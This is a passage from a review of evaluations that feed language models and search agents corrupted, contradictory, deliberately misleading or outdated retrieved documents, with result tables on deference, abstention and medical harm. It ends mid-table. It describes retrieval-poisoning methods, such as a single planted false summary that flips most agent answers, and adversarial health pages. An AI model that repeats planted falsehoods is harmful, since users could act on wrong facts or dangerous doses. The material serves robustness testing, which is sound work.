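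m = max( 1, ⌊3p⌋ )

The brackets mean "round down", and "max" sets a minimum of one, so shares of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 produced one, one, two and three corrupted passages. The row that Fasolino published as clean contained one corrupted passage, the same number as the next row.

The results showed signs of this. In the supposedly clean row, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. Compared with the answers to untouched passages, fourteen answers had changed from right to wrong and only one from wrong to right. Fasolino had attributed the difference to random variation and strict marking, but a reviewer thought it was too lopsided for that and asked for a search for an error.

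In the corrected version, the program checks that the two prompts are identical when a run calls for no corruption. Over 147 such runs, the model repeated its answer word for word 88.4 percent of the time, and only one answer changed between right and wrong. The program also records which edits it made, because a rule for changing numbers has no effect on a passage without numbers. When set to change a number in all three passages, it succeeded in only 6 percent of runs. Fasolino withdrew an earlier ranking of the three kinds of edit because they had introduced different amounts of corruption.

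The new results count the edits that took place:

| | No passage corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled (%) | 0.4 | 35.7 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| 95% interval for fooled | 0.0–1.3 | 25.0–47.6 | 40.1–66.5 | 51.5–92.0 |
| Abstained (%) | 31.3 | 34.8 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| Repeated a planted error (%) | 0.0 | 10.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Number of runs | 418 | 511 | 289 | 105 |

"Fooled" covers every answer that was right with clean passages but not with corrupted ones, including abstentions. With three corrupted passages, the model abstained four times as often as it repeated a planted error, so abstentions made up much of the damage. In some answers, the model quoted the false value and then said the evidence was insufficient.

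Each clean answer has a matching corrupted one, but the number of successful edits depended on the text of the passages, so the columns contain different mixtures of questions. This could explain part of the table's steady rise from 35.7 to 72.0 percent. The study also had only 37 distinct questions, which is another reason for caution.

The study included two further controls. With no passages, the model answered 83.7 percent of questions correctly, compared with 77.6 percent with clean passages. With true but irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs, although it could evidently answer most of the questions without passages. This followed the prompt's instruction to answer only from the passages. That instruction also barred the model from overriding a false passage, so its fooled rate is weak evidence of whether it could have recognised the error.

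### Editing documents in one store

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) compared several kinds and degrees of corruption on the same questions. They turned each of the 14,042 test questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, into a short reference document that named the correct option. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, then produced 12 corrupted versions of each document, covering four types of corruption at three severities. Including the clean versions, there were 182,546 documents.

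All of them went into one store, with labels for their type and severity. To test subtle contradictions, for example, a filter hid everything else from the search, which then returned the five best matches. Separate stores might have differed in how they indexed the documents, and such differences could have affected the results. The four corruptions worked like this:

| Corruption | What changed in the document | What severity varied | Still named the correct option as the answer? |
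|---|---|---|---|
| Factual corruption | A wrong option replaced the correct answer | How plausible the wrong option was | No |
| Contradiction | An added statement named a different answer | How assertive the statement was | Yes, beside a wrong one |
| Numeric typo | A digit went missing, appeared or changed place | Size of the error | Yes |
| Filler text | Two or three off-topic sentences followed the original | Distance from the topic | Yes |

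Five models each answered 700 questions under 15 conditions, for a total of 52,500 answers. The conditions were the 12 corruptions, clean documents, no documents, and a mixed store with no filter. The prompt did not warn that documents might be wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three severities where they apply.

| Documents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
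|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Filler text | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Numeric typo | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Mixed store | 95.0 | 82.4 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |
| Contradiction | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Factual corruption | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |

The models scored almost equally with clean documents, as expected when each document gives the letter of the correct option. The differences appear in the bottom row. A model that always copied the document would score 100 percent with clean documents and zero with factual corruption, so Qwen3-32B overrode about three false documents in ten, and Opus about three in four.

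Qwen3-32B did better than Opus 4.6 without documents and far worse with false ones. Yang, Ma and Du conclude that a model's own knowledge does not predict how well it handles corrupted evidence. The 45-point gap under factual corruption is too large to dismiss, but the scores without documents are less reliable. They suggest that Opus 4.6 has less knowledge than the older Sonnet 4, which would be odd. The scoring program took the first A, B, C or D in each reply as the answer. If it counted letters inside words, a reply beginning "Based on" would be scored as B. Such errors could have lowered some of these scores.

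#### How much is built in

The small losses from typos and filler text are partly a result of the test design. A typo might turn "C) 100" into "C) 10", but the document still gives C as the correct answer, and only the letter is scored. The same typo in a price list or a dosing table could produce a wrong answer. Many MMLU answers contain no number, so a typo in a number cannot affect them. The only automatic check that Yang, Ma and Du describe was of the documents' format, and Fasolino's study showed that requested edits are not always made.

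Filler text also left the correct answer in place, if the paper's appendix is right. The appendix describes adding a few sentences to the original, while the main text describes replacing the content with uninformative material. These two conditions are more useful as controls, because they show that an edit by Claude 3 Haiku does not by itself lower accuracy much. That makes it more likely that the false answers caused the large drops in the bottom two rows.

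The severity grades are harder to interpret. Under factual corruption, no model's accuracy varied by more than about 3 points between subtle, moderate and obvious versions. ClashEval's graded changes had a clear effect, but they could range from slightly wrong numbers to absurd ones, whereas an MMLU question has only three wrong options, all presented in the same authoritative wording. Claude 3 Haiku produced the grades from an instruction, and nobody checked whether people would find the "obvious" errors more obvious. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) instead defines severity by quantity, altering either 40 or 70 percent of the affected sentences. This is easier to reproduce, but it measures how much of the text changed, not how noticeable the change is.

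Severity did matter for contradictions, but several models did worst with moderate ones rather than obvious ones. Sonnet 4 scored 55.7 percent with subtle contradictions, 41.1 with moderate ones and 56.1 with obvious ones. DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and Llama also did worst with the moderate version, scoring 8 to 11 points lower than with the obvious one, while Opus barely changed. These dips are larger than sampling error would explain. Perhaps models discount obvious contradictions as suspicious and subtle ones because they are hedged. But every model read the same documents, generated by Claude 3 Haiku, so a quirk in how it wrote the moderate versions could have caused all the dips.

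The mixed store was milder than the worst corruption for every model. About 79 percent of the passages retrieved from it were corrupted, but half of the corrupted versions still gave only the correct letter. Counting the clean version, seven of the 13 versions of each document supported only the right answer, and three supported only a wrong one. Yang, Ma and Du rightly warn against treating the mixed score as a worst case.

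The earlier *Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mixed good and defective documents in sets of ten, in fixed proportions. On single-step questions, the correctness of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18.0 percent with no good documents to 44.9 percent with one and 84.1 percent with ten. The test's categories are less useful for telling defects apart, because "low quality" documents could be false, nearly empty or badly formatted.

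### Adding one false document

In RAGStress, the model did not choose what it read. Search agents, which decide what to look up and when to stop, might do better because they can check a doubtful claim. *DRNoise* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks, each in a clean and a noisy version. Both versions have the same searchable documents, except that the noisy one adds a document that directly states a false answer.

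One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single truthful document gives the answer, so the agent has to combine a directory of supplier codes, certificate dates and delivery records, which lead to Brindle Components. A second set of records, from accounts and the delivery gate, leads to the same supplier. The noisy version also includes a short trade-press review that praises Orison Fabrication for meeting both conditions.

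The researchers wrote the tasks and the 1,750 documents for them by hand, and placed them in a larger collection of unrelated pages. The tasks fall into ten families, including ranking, adding up costs and choosing dates. Besides accuracy, the researchers report conditional deference, the share of tasks solved in the clean version for which the agent gave the planted false answer in the noisy one. The table shows percentages averaged over three runs:

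| Model | Correct, clean | Correct, noisy | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

One document lowered the four capable models' scores by 66 to 88 points. Qwen3-32B's score fell by only 7, but it had solved few tasks to begin with. On the ten yes-or-no tasks, any wrong "yes" or "no" matches the planted answer, so apparent deference there could be ordinary error. But those tasks do not explain the result, because excluding them from a single GPT-5.4 run raised deference from 84 percent to at least 87 percent.

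*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found a similar effect in agents that write research reports. None of the reports endorsed the selected false conclusions at first, but on average 54.7 percent did after one misleading document entered the search results. Adding more misleading documents made little difference.

#### Why the agents gave in

The agents did find truthful records. In the GPT-5.4 run, the searches for each of the 100 noisy tasks returned both the false summary and at least one true record. But the agent averaged only 4.5 searches per task, down from 7.1 on the clean tasks, and found a complete set of records for only 16 tasks, down from 45, which suggests that it stopped too early. It evidently did not always need a complete set, though, since it solved 81 of the clean tasks, at least 36 of them without one.

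The paper includes a simple model of how early stopping could cause such a collapse. Suppose that disproving the false summary takes m further searches, and that an agent that has seen the summary gives up with probability s before each one. The probability that it gives the false answer is then

1 − (1 − s)^m

If s is 0.2 and m is 5, this is about 67 percent. The same agent could have perfect accuracy in the clean version, where no summary leads it to stop. Allowing more searches wouldn't help because the agent never uses them. The researchers did not estimate s or m for real agents, so the formula only shows what could happen.

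Early stopping is only part of the explanation. In another supplier task, the agent found a record showing that Rook Machining's delivery was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. By then it had seen enough to identify the right supplier. It searched twice more, saw the late delivery again, and still answered Rook Machining. It made nine searches in total, compared with five in the clean version.

Several variations on the noisy test show what made GPT-5.4 more or less likely to accept the false claim. Conditional deference is measured here on the 81 tasks the model had solved in the clean run.

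| Change to the noisy test | Tasks correct (of 100) | Conditional deference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0 |
| General instruction to verify the answer | 28 | 69.1 |
| Instruction to check summaries against records | 67 | 19.8 |
| False claim in an anonymous forum post | 35 | 54.3 |
| False claim in an official audit report | 12 | 82.7 |
| A direct true report in place of one set of records | 63 | 35.8 |

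The instruction to check summaries worked much better than the general one, but it practically described the trap. The agent was more sceptical of a forum post, which also hedged its claim, but a trade review persuaded it as much as an official audit did. With all the records for a task and the false summary in the prompt, GPT-5.4 solved 91 out of 100 tasks, so it could usually compare the evidence when it did not have to search for it.

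Much of the effect depends on the test deliberately making the false answer easy to read off and the true one harder to work out. Many real questions have this form, but an agent may have good reason to trust a convenient summary if most summaries are accurate. The main comparison cannot show whether an agent distinguishes true summaries from false ones, because the clean version contains no summary. *EchoSpec* (2026) includes this control by comparing a collection that contains paraphrased copies of a false claim with one that contains the same number of copies of the true claim. Adding a true summary to DRNoise would similarly distinguish a failure to check from a general preference for direct answers.

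### Replacing the search engine

An agent can rephrase its search after a poor result, so testers who prepare documents in advance cannot fully control what it sees. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search engine with a language model, Gemma-4-31B, which writes one document of about 100 words for each search.

For every search, the simulator uses probabilities set by the tester to determine separately whether the document should look trustworthy, be relevant and be factually correct. Factually correct documents draw on evidence supplied with the question sets. Irrelevant ones answer an unrelated question, and untrustworthy ones imitate sensational websites but keep the facts correct.

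Rousseau and colleagues tested 12 systems on 400 questions, half from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from Wikipedia, and half from BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require long searches. They lowered one property at a time to 50 or 0 percent and kept the other two at 100. With the fully sound condition this gave seven scenarios and 33,600 runs. The results for three systems, in percent, show how differently they responded:

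| System | Documents | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | All sound | 80.2 | 0.2 | 19.5 |
| | Untrustworthy style | 79.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 |
| | Irrelevant | 14.5 | 0.0 | 79.2 |
| | False | 10.5 | 0.0 | 89.5 |
| SpiqaDR | All sound | 61.0 | 8.5 | 30.5 |
| | Untrustworthy style | 63.7 | 6.5 | 29.8 |
| | Irrelevant | 4.5 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| | False | 4.8 | 15.2 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | All sound | 71.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
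| | Untrustworthy style | 62.0 | 22.5 | 15.5 |
| | Irrelevant | 31.2 | 44.0 | 24.8 |
| | False | 29.0 | 45.0 | 26.0 |

Search-R1 and SpiqaDR are small open models trained to search. A document's style had little effect on either, and Search-R1 almost never abstained. SpiqaDR often abstained when the documents were irrelevant but usually accepted false ones. GPT-5-mini was more cautious in both cases, though it still answered about a quarter of the questions incorrectly.

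The false documents were often blatantly wrong. Gemma was instructed to introduce severe errors, and one sample describes Claude Debussy, who died in 1918, as a Baroque composer of the 17th century. Accepting such an error is a worse sign than accepting a subtle one, but rejecting it would not show that an agent can detect subtle errors. On obscure topics, even a severe error may be impossible to recognise from general knowledge.

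Here too, some supposedly sound documents may contain errors. Three people checked a sample of 50 documents, with two of them judging each one. They rated supposedly factual documents as not factual in 13 of 69 judgements, and supposedly false documents as factual in only one of 31. If the checkers were right, the systems' measured accuracy with "all sound" documents may be too low.

#### Giving credit for caution

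Because plain accuracy gives no credit for a sensible abstention, Rousseau and colleagues sort the runs into five outcomes: correct, wrong, abstained, ran out of searches, and failed to produce a properly marked answer. They also combine these into a reliability-aware score. Let t, r and f be the shares of documents in a scenario that looked trustworthy, were relevant and were factual. The reliability of the evidence is

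ρ = t × r × f

A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong or improperly marked answer scores 0. Abstaining or running out of the permitted 100 searches scores 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of documents that are sound. Abstaining therefore earns full credit when all the documents are false and none when all are sound.

The score distinguishes cautious models from overconfident ones. Across the three scenarios with one property at 0 percent, GPT-5-nano with medium effort averaged 41 percent correct answers and a score of 0.84. Search-R1 was correct nearly as often, at 35 percent, but scored only 0.37 because most of its other answers were wrong.

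But a system can also score well by failing to finish. GPT-5-mini with high effort had the best score under those conditions, 0.96, with only 27 percent correct. In most of these runs it reached the limit of 100 searches without answering. It also did this in 32 percent of runs with fully sound documents, where its score fell to 0.63. A high score under bad conditions should therefore be read alongside the score under good ones, just as a rejection rate should be read alongside a use rate. Rousseau and colleagues acknowledge that giving up explicitly may deserve more credit than searching until the limit.

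Their treatment of style is also open to dispute. When every document looks untrustworthy, ρ is zero, so a model earns full credit for abstaining even though all the documents are relevant and true. They argue that nobody should have to rely on a source that looks unreliable. That rule is reasonable for an unfamiliar website, but a score based on it doesn't measure whether a model recognises false claims.

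#### Memory and agreement

Results differed greatly between the two question sets, which the pooled figures don't show. With only false documents, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60 percent of the HotpotQA questions correctly. It had scored 65.5 percent without any search, so it probably answered most of them from memory. On BrowseComp-Plus, the systems scored close to zero both with no search and with only false documents, so abstention was usually the only good response left. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that HotpotQA should not serve as a test of search agents unless the testers also measure performance without search.

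When half the documents were false, an agent could in principle work out the answer by searching repeatedly. Agreement between documents was a good sign of truth, because the true ones all drew on the same evidence and Gemma invented each set of errors separately. Agreement is less reliable outside the simulator, where one website may copy another's mistake. The repeated false claims in *EchoSpec* represent this harder case, in which an agent has to consider where the agreeing documents got their information.

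## Errors that could cause harm

Most of the tests described so far count every accepted error equally. But a letter may come back if the postal assistant repeats a misprinted price, whereas a patient may get an overdose if a hospital's assistant repeats a misprinted dose.

An error is safety-relevant if accepting it would change an action in a way that could hurt someone. A false statement is not safety-relevant if nobody would act on it or if acting on it would be harmless.

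Isotretinoin is an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. If a page about it gives ten times the right dose, a prescriber who trusts the page may harm the patient. If the page has lost its warning against use in pregnancy, the result may be just as bad, although everything left on the page is true. If the page dates a clinical trial to 2006 instead of 2009, the error will almost certainly not change what the prescriber does. A wrong year could still matter if someone used it to choose between two guidelines and followed one that its publisher had withdrawn.

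The size of an error is a poor guide to its danger. In ClashEval, GPT-4o accepted an error of 50 percent. For a drug with a narrow safe range, such as lithium, a dose 50 percent too high could poison someone.

Much of the harm in medical advice from language models comes from omissions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) collected 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and had experts rate 4,249 possible actions. Across 20 language models and four clinical retrieval tools, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, and omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately on harm from omissions and harm from bad advice. On its scale, average harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 for omissions and never exceeded 0.61 for bad advice. Neither study planted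 defects in documents, so these figures don't show how often a page with a missing warning leads to a dangerous answer. Most corruption tests can't show this either, because they replace one value with another.

Abstention can also cause harm. In NOHARM, a hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than any of the systems tested.

### Weighting errors by harm

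A test can reflect these differences by giving each error i a weight wᵢ for the harm it could cause. If aᵢ is 1 when the model adopts the error and 0 when it doesn't, then

harm-weighted adoption = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ

All the numbers in this example are invented. Adopting an omission means recommending the drug without the missing warning.

| Error | Number in test | Weight of each | Adopted by model A | Adopted by model B |
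|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 10 | 100 | 0 | 4 |
| Omitted contraindication | 20 | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong publication year | 70 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | | 10 | 10 |

Each model adopts 10 of the 100 errors, but the errors carry different weights, which add up to 2,070. The errors that model A adopts have a total weight of 59, so it scores 2.9 percent, while model B's have a total weight of 651, so it scores 31.4 percent. A few cases largely determine these scores. If model A had adopted one wrong dose instead of one wrong year, its score would have risen to 7.6 percent.

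Somebody has to choose the weights, and the choice can change how models rank. It hardly matters for A and B, because A does better whenever a wrong dose and an omitted contraindication together weigh more than two wrong years. But suppose a model C adopts one wrong dose and nine omitted contraindications. It scores 26.6 percent, which is better than B. If the weights for doses and contraindications are swapped, C scores 37.0 percent and B scores 27.3 percent, so B does better. Which of the two errors is worse depends on the drug and the patient, so reasonable people could rank B and C differently.

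Expert ratings only partly settle how to weigh harmful errors against each other. The specialists in the NOHARM study largely agreed on which actions were appropriate, and their ratings were within two points of each other 95.5 percent of the time. The researchers then gave mild, moderate and severe errors increasing weights. Experts can agree on that order without agreeing on how many mild errors are as bad as one severe one. Harms also differ in kind. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses several language models to grade medical answers, includes psychological harm, economic harm and harm to a patient's autonomy, and there is no natural scale for comparing these with a physical injury.

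Testers can avoid much of the difficulty by reporting each level of severity separately. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave models 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with notes from an imaginary clinician who had missed the diagnosis and proposed harmful next steps. Experts graded these steps on a World Health Organization scale. The table shows the percentage that four of the 21 model versions repeated:

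| Model | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 87.9 | 90.2 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.5 | 90.9 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.3 | 48.5 | 37.7 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39.0 | 34.3 | 31.1 | 11.1 |

The rate fell with each increase in severity for 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-5 was less than half as likely to repeat a potentially fatal suggestion as a mild one, while GPT-4o repeated most suggestions of every kind. The last column probably covers few suggestions, since its figures are all multiples of 1/27. The suggestions came from a colleague's notes, which a model may treat differently from a retrieved page.

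### Health questions with good and bad documents

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) measured how retrieved documents change language models' answers to common health questions. The study used 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other treatments from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. For each question, TREC's assessors had already labelled news stories and web pages as helpful (correct, credible and useful) or harmful (contrary to the medical consensus).

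The team added six kinds of document that a language model had written to mislead. Some reworded or imitated harmful pages, some reversed the claims in helpful ones, and some argued for the wrong answer from scratch. Each prompt in the main experiment contained a question and one document. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether the answer took the correct side. The table gives the percentage of answers that did so when the question was neutrally worded:

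| Document in the prompt | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Helpful page | 98.2 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Harmful page | 37.7 | 43.4 | 70.3 | 80.2 |
| Harmful page, rewritten | 60.7 | 55.9 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| Helpful page, claims reversed | 34.5 | 37.1 | 78.8 | 82.9 |
| Written from scratch to mislead | 4.4 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 31.1 |

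Given one ordinary harmful page, GPT-4.1 failed to take the correct side in 62.3 percent of its answers to general health questions. Four smaller or older models did about as badly. When the documents were written from scratch, none of the six models answered more than 5 percent of these questions correctly.

These rates don't measure how often models give dangerous advice, because nobody graded the questions by how harmful a wrong answer would be. The questions include whether duct tape removes warts and whether toothpaste clears pimples, and a wrong answer to either is unlikely to cause much harm.

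Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that the documents written from scratch did the most damage because they weren't tied to the wording of existing pages, and so could be more fluent, confident and complete. They didn't measure any of these qualities. Directness may matter as much, since such a document addresses the exact question and supports one answer throughout, whereas an ordinary web page may hedge or spend most of its length on something else. Intent to mislead doesn't by itself make a document more damaging, since rewritten harmful pages did less damage than the originals. However, the two rows weight the questions somewhat differently because the number of documents per question varied.

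The models resisted false claims about COVID-19 much better than those on other topics. The team thinks developers may have trained them more carefully on COVID-19. But the COVID-19 documents were news stories from early in the pandemic, while the others were general web pages, so the difference in documents could also explain the gap.

The wording of the question also affected accuracy. Some versions presented a claim as something "my doctor told me", and others as something the user had heard and didn't believe. With no document, GPT-4.1 was right on 92.5 percent of general questions when the user leaned towards the correct answer and 66.7 percent when the user leaned towards the wrong one. With a harmful page, the figures were 50.9 and 32.6 percent. The paper describes this pattern as consistent across models and question sets, but its tables contain several exceptions, especially for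 COVID-19.

#### Adding helpful documents

The team tested combinations of documents only on GPT-4.1. On general questions worded in favour of the correct answer, the model was right 1.7 percent of the time when given a document written from scratch to mislead. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1 percent when the helpful page came first and 45.0 percent when it came second. The model was still wrong more often than not, and far less accurate than with no documents, when it was right 92.5 percent of the time.

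In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a master's thesis that includes this study, Amirshahi (2026) concludes that even one helpful document in an otherwise misleading set substantially improves the answers. The results for pairs support this, but in larger sets the proportion of helpful passages mattered. GPT-4.1 was almost always right with eight helpful passages and two misleading ones. With two helpful passages and eight written from scratch to mislead, it was right on only about 4 percent of general questions, hardly better than with no helpful passage.

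In the thesis's second study, five models judged scientific claims about COVID-19 and rumours from the news. The models often reversed their verdicts when the evidence supported the opposite conclusion. As in the first study, documents written from scratch were more harmful than naturally occurring ones. Unlike GPT-4.1 in the first study, these models were also sensitive to document order.

### Conflicting evidence and its order

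Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, examined confidence and looked more closely at the order of evidence. They used HealthContradict, a set of 920 items built from TREC's health questions. Each item has a yes-or-no question, a page that supports the correct answer and a page that contradicts it. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered the questions with neither page, one page, and both pages in each order.

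The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities a model gave to "yes" and "no". In a well-calibrated model, answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. To measure departures from this, the researchers sorted answers into ten bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, n is the total, and the other two terms are the band's accuracy and average confidence. Zero is ideal. The table gives averages over the six models:

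| Pages in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 0.151 |
| Correct only | 91.6 | 0.057 |
| Incorrect only | 42.5 | 0.456 |
| Both, correct first | 82.5 | 0.084 |
| Both, incorrect first | 71.4 | 0.168 |

Reading the incorrect page instead of the correct one lowered the models' accuracy by 49 points but their confidence by only about 5. A user who relied on a model's confidence would get almost no warning that its answer was wrong.

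The prompt probably contributed to the low accuracy. It told models to use their own knowledge when they had no page, but to answer from the text when they were given one. As in Fasolino's study, this makes the score weak evidence of whether the models could recognise a false page.

Comparing the two orders avoids this problem, because the instruction and the pages are the same in both. All six models did better with the correct page first. The gap ranged from 2.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B, which could be chance, to 19.3 points for Phi-4. On average, reversing the page order changed 18.6 percent of answers. With the incorrect page first, the models did worse than with no pages, even though the correct page was also supplied.

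In one case, Qwen3-8B was given two pages and asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol. It answered yes with near certainty when the correct page came first, and no with near certainty when the order was reversed. Yet the pages barely conflict, which shows how little a naturally occurring "incorrect" page can differ from a correct one. One recommends exercise because it raises protective HDL cholesterol and lowers triglycerides (another blood fat), while the other states that exercise doesn't lower cholesterol directly but does strengthen the heart.

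In the Waterloo study, GPT-4.1 did slightly better when the correct page came second, so putting the correct page first isn't always best. A search system also can't put the correct page in the best position without knowing which page is correct.

Han and colleagues also tried to make the models abstain when they were likely to be wrong. When only the incorrect page was present, answering only the quarter of questions on which the models were most confident lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Combining confidence with a separate detector did 33.4 points better than confidence alone at the same setting. But the researchers trained the detector on labelled examples from the same condition, so it didn't need to identify whether the page was wrong. TREC's health tracks have only a few dozen questions each, so the 920 items must reuse many of them. If the same question appeared in both training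 and testing, the detector may partly have learned which questions the models got wrong.

### Dangerous errors that graders miss

A program can check a yes-or-no answer, but a paragraph of medical advice needs a grader, which is often another language model. Testers may give the grader a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth a set number of points. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubric scores fall when an answer contains a dangerous error.

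OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three medical benchmarks. A second model then inserted one error into a copy of each answer and changed as little else as possible. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications and advice to wait when a patient needed care. A grader scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 of the altered answers, and 80.3 percent of their judgements were that the error would change a diagnosis or treatment. These judgements cover only whether an error would change an action, which is half of the definition of a safety-relevant error. The researchers chose this test because harm is hard to judge without a patient's full history.

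The table shows how often the inserted error failed to lower the score, in percent:

| Inserted error | HealthBench | LiveMedBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 13 kinds | 68.9 | 83.9 | 93.0 |
| Wrong dose | 80.1 | 91.1 | 96.4 |
| Missed contraindication | 43.3 | 77.3 | 76.7 |
| Advice to wait when care is needed | 27.2 | 64.1 | 89.8 |

The two scores were usually identical, but sometimes the altered answer scored higher. On HealthBench, a wrong dose lowered the score in 19.9 percent of pairs and raised it in 11.6 percent. Inconsistent grading would move scores in both directions, so some of the drops that looked like detected errors were probably also due to chance.

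The rubrics are a large part of why graders missed these errors. Rubric writers can anticipate that an answer should recommend urgent care, but they can't list every wrong number it might contain. HealthBench Professional, where graders missed the most, has about two criteria per question, compared with about eleven in HealthBench. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of right and wrong answers, removing the criteria that checked specific facts raised the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs from 3.6 to 39 percent.

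A test of defective documents could therefore miss most of the damage if it relies on such a grader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misprinted pages cause a model to give a wrong dose in 40 of 100 answers. At HealthBench's rates, the score would fall for about eight of those answers and rise for about five, so the model would look almost unaffected. Weighting errors by harm wouldn't help with the ones the grader never recorded. A rubric might even reward an answer for mentioning that its sources conflict, although the answer still gives the dangerous dose. The Waterloo grader also recorded only which side an answer took, so it would have passed an answer that correctly recommended a treatment but at a dangerous dose.

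Controlled corruptions avoid this problem because testers know exactly what they changed. They can add a criterion for whether the answer recommends the misprinted dose or includes the warning they removed from the page. Farrow and colleagues tried broader criteria that specified the kind of error but not its details. These caught 90.6 percent of fabricated evidence, but they also led the grader to reject genuine studies published after its training data ended.

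The researchers also had a model check each claim in an answer against search results. In 380 pairs where the rubric had given both versions the same score, this check caught about 78 percent of the inserted errors. It also flagged claims in 55.3 percent of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong, since nobody had verified the original answers. A grader that searches for evidence also depends on the documents it finds, so an outdated or misprinted page could cause it to misjudge a claim.

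## Outdated evidence

Unlike a misprinted price, an outdated price was once right and can still correctly answer some questions. Suppose the postal service printed a leaflet in January 2025 giving the price of a letter stamp as 80 cents, then raised the price to 90 cents on 1 April 2026. Whether the leaflet is sound evidence depends on three dates: when it was written, when the price changed, and the date the question is about.

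| Question | When the customer asks | Date the question is about | The 2025 leaflet is |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much is a stamp? | March 2026 | March 2026 | Sound |
| How much is a stamp? | May 2026 | May 2026 | Stale |
| How much should I have paid in February? | May 2026 | February 2026 | Sound |

For the last question, the new price list is misleading, although it is correct about today's price. Temporal applicability means that a document's claim holds at the date the question is about, which can't be judged from the writing date alone. A leaflet printed on 31 March 2026 is out of date the next day, while a 2015 page on how to address an envelope may still be right. If a press release from February 2026 announces the 90-cent price, a model that overlooks the starting date will give the wrong price for March.

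Testers can make a sound document outdated by changing only the date of the question, which avoids the side effects of editing the text.

### Correct answers lost to old documents

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) contains 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one legal example, US courts deferred to federal agencies' reading of unclear laws for four decades, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024. Each case has a question, the old and current answers, and a short document for each answer, based on an official source that bears a date. Nobody tampered with the documents, despite the word "poisoning" in the title.

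The poisoning rate is the share of a model's correct answers that an old document overturns:

P = (1 / |E|) Σ 1[ answer with the old document ≠ current answer ]

E is the set of questions the model answered correctly with no document, and |E| is their number. The sum runs over E, and the bracket equals 1 for each answer that is no longer correct. If 15 of 50 correct answers become incorrect, P is 30 percent. P is close to ClashEval's context bias, except that the document was once true.

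The failure rate counts unclear answers as well as outdated ones, but most failures seem to be outdated answers. Where Ahmed and colleagues separate the two, 33 of one model's 36 failures and 32 of another's 35 gave the outdated recommendation. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 185 of 200.

The prompt made a large difference. In the neutral version, the document had a plain heading with its year, and the model received no instruction about it. The strongest version headed the same old document "most current" and told the model that "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". The table gives the percentage of correct answers lost by two small open models from 2024:

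| Subject | Qwen2.5-7B, neutral | Qwen2.5-7B, told to follow | Llama-3.1-8B, neutral | Llama-3.1-8B, told to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
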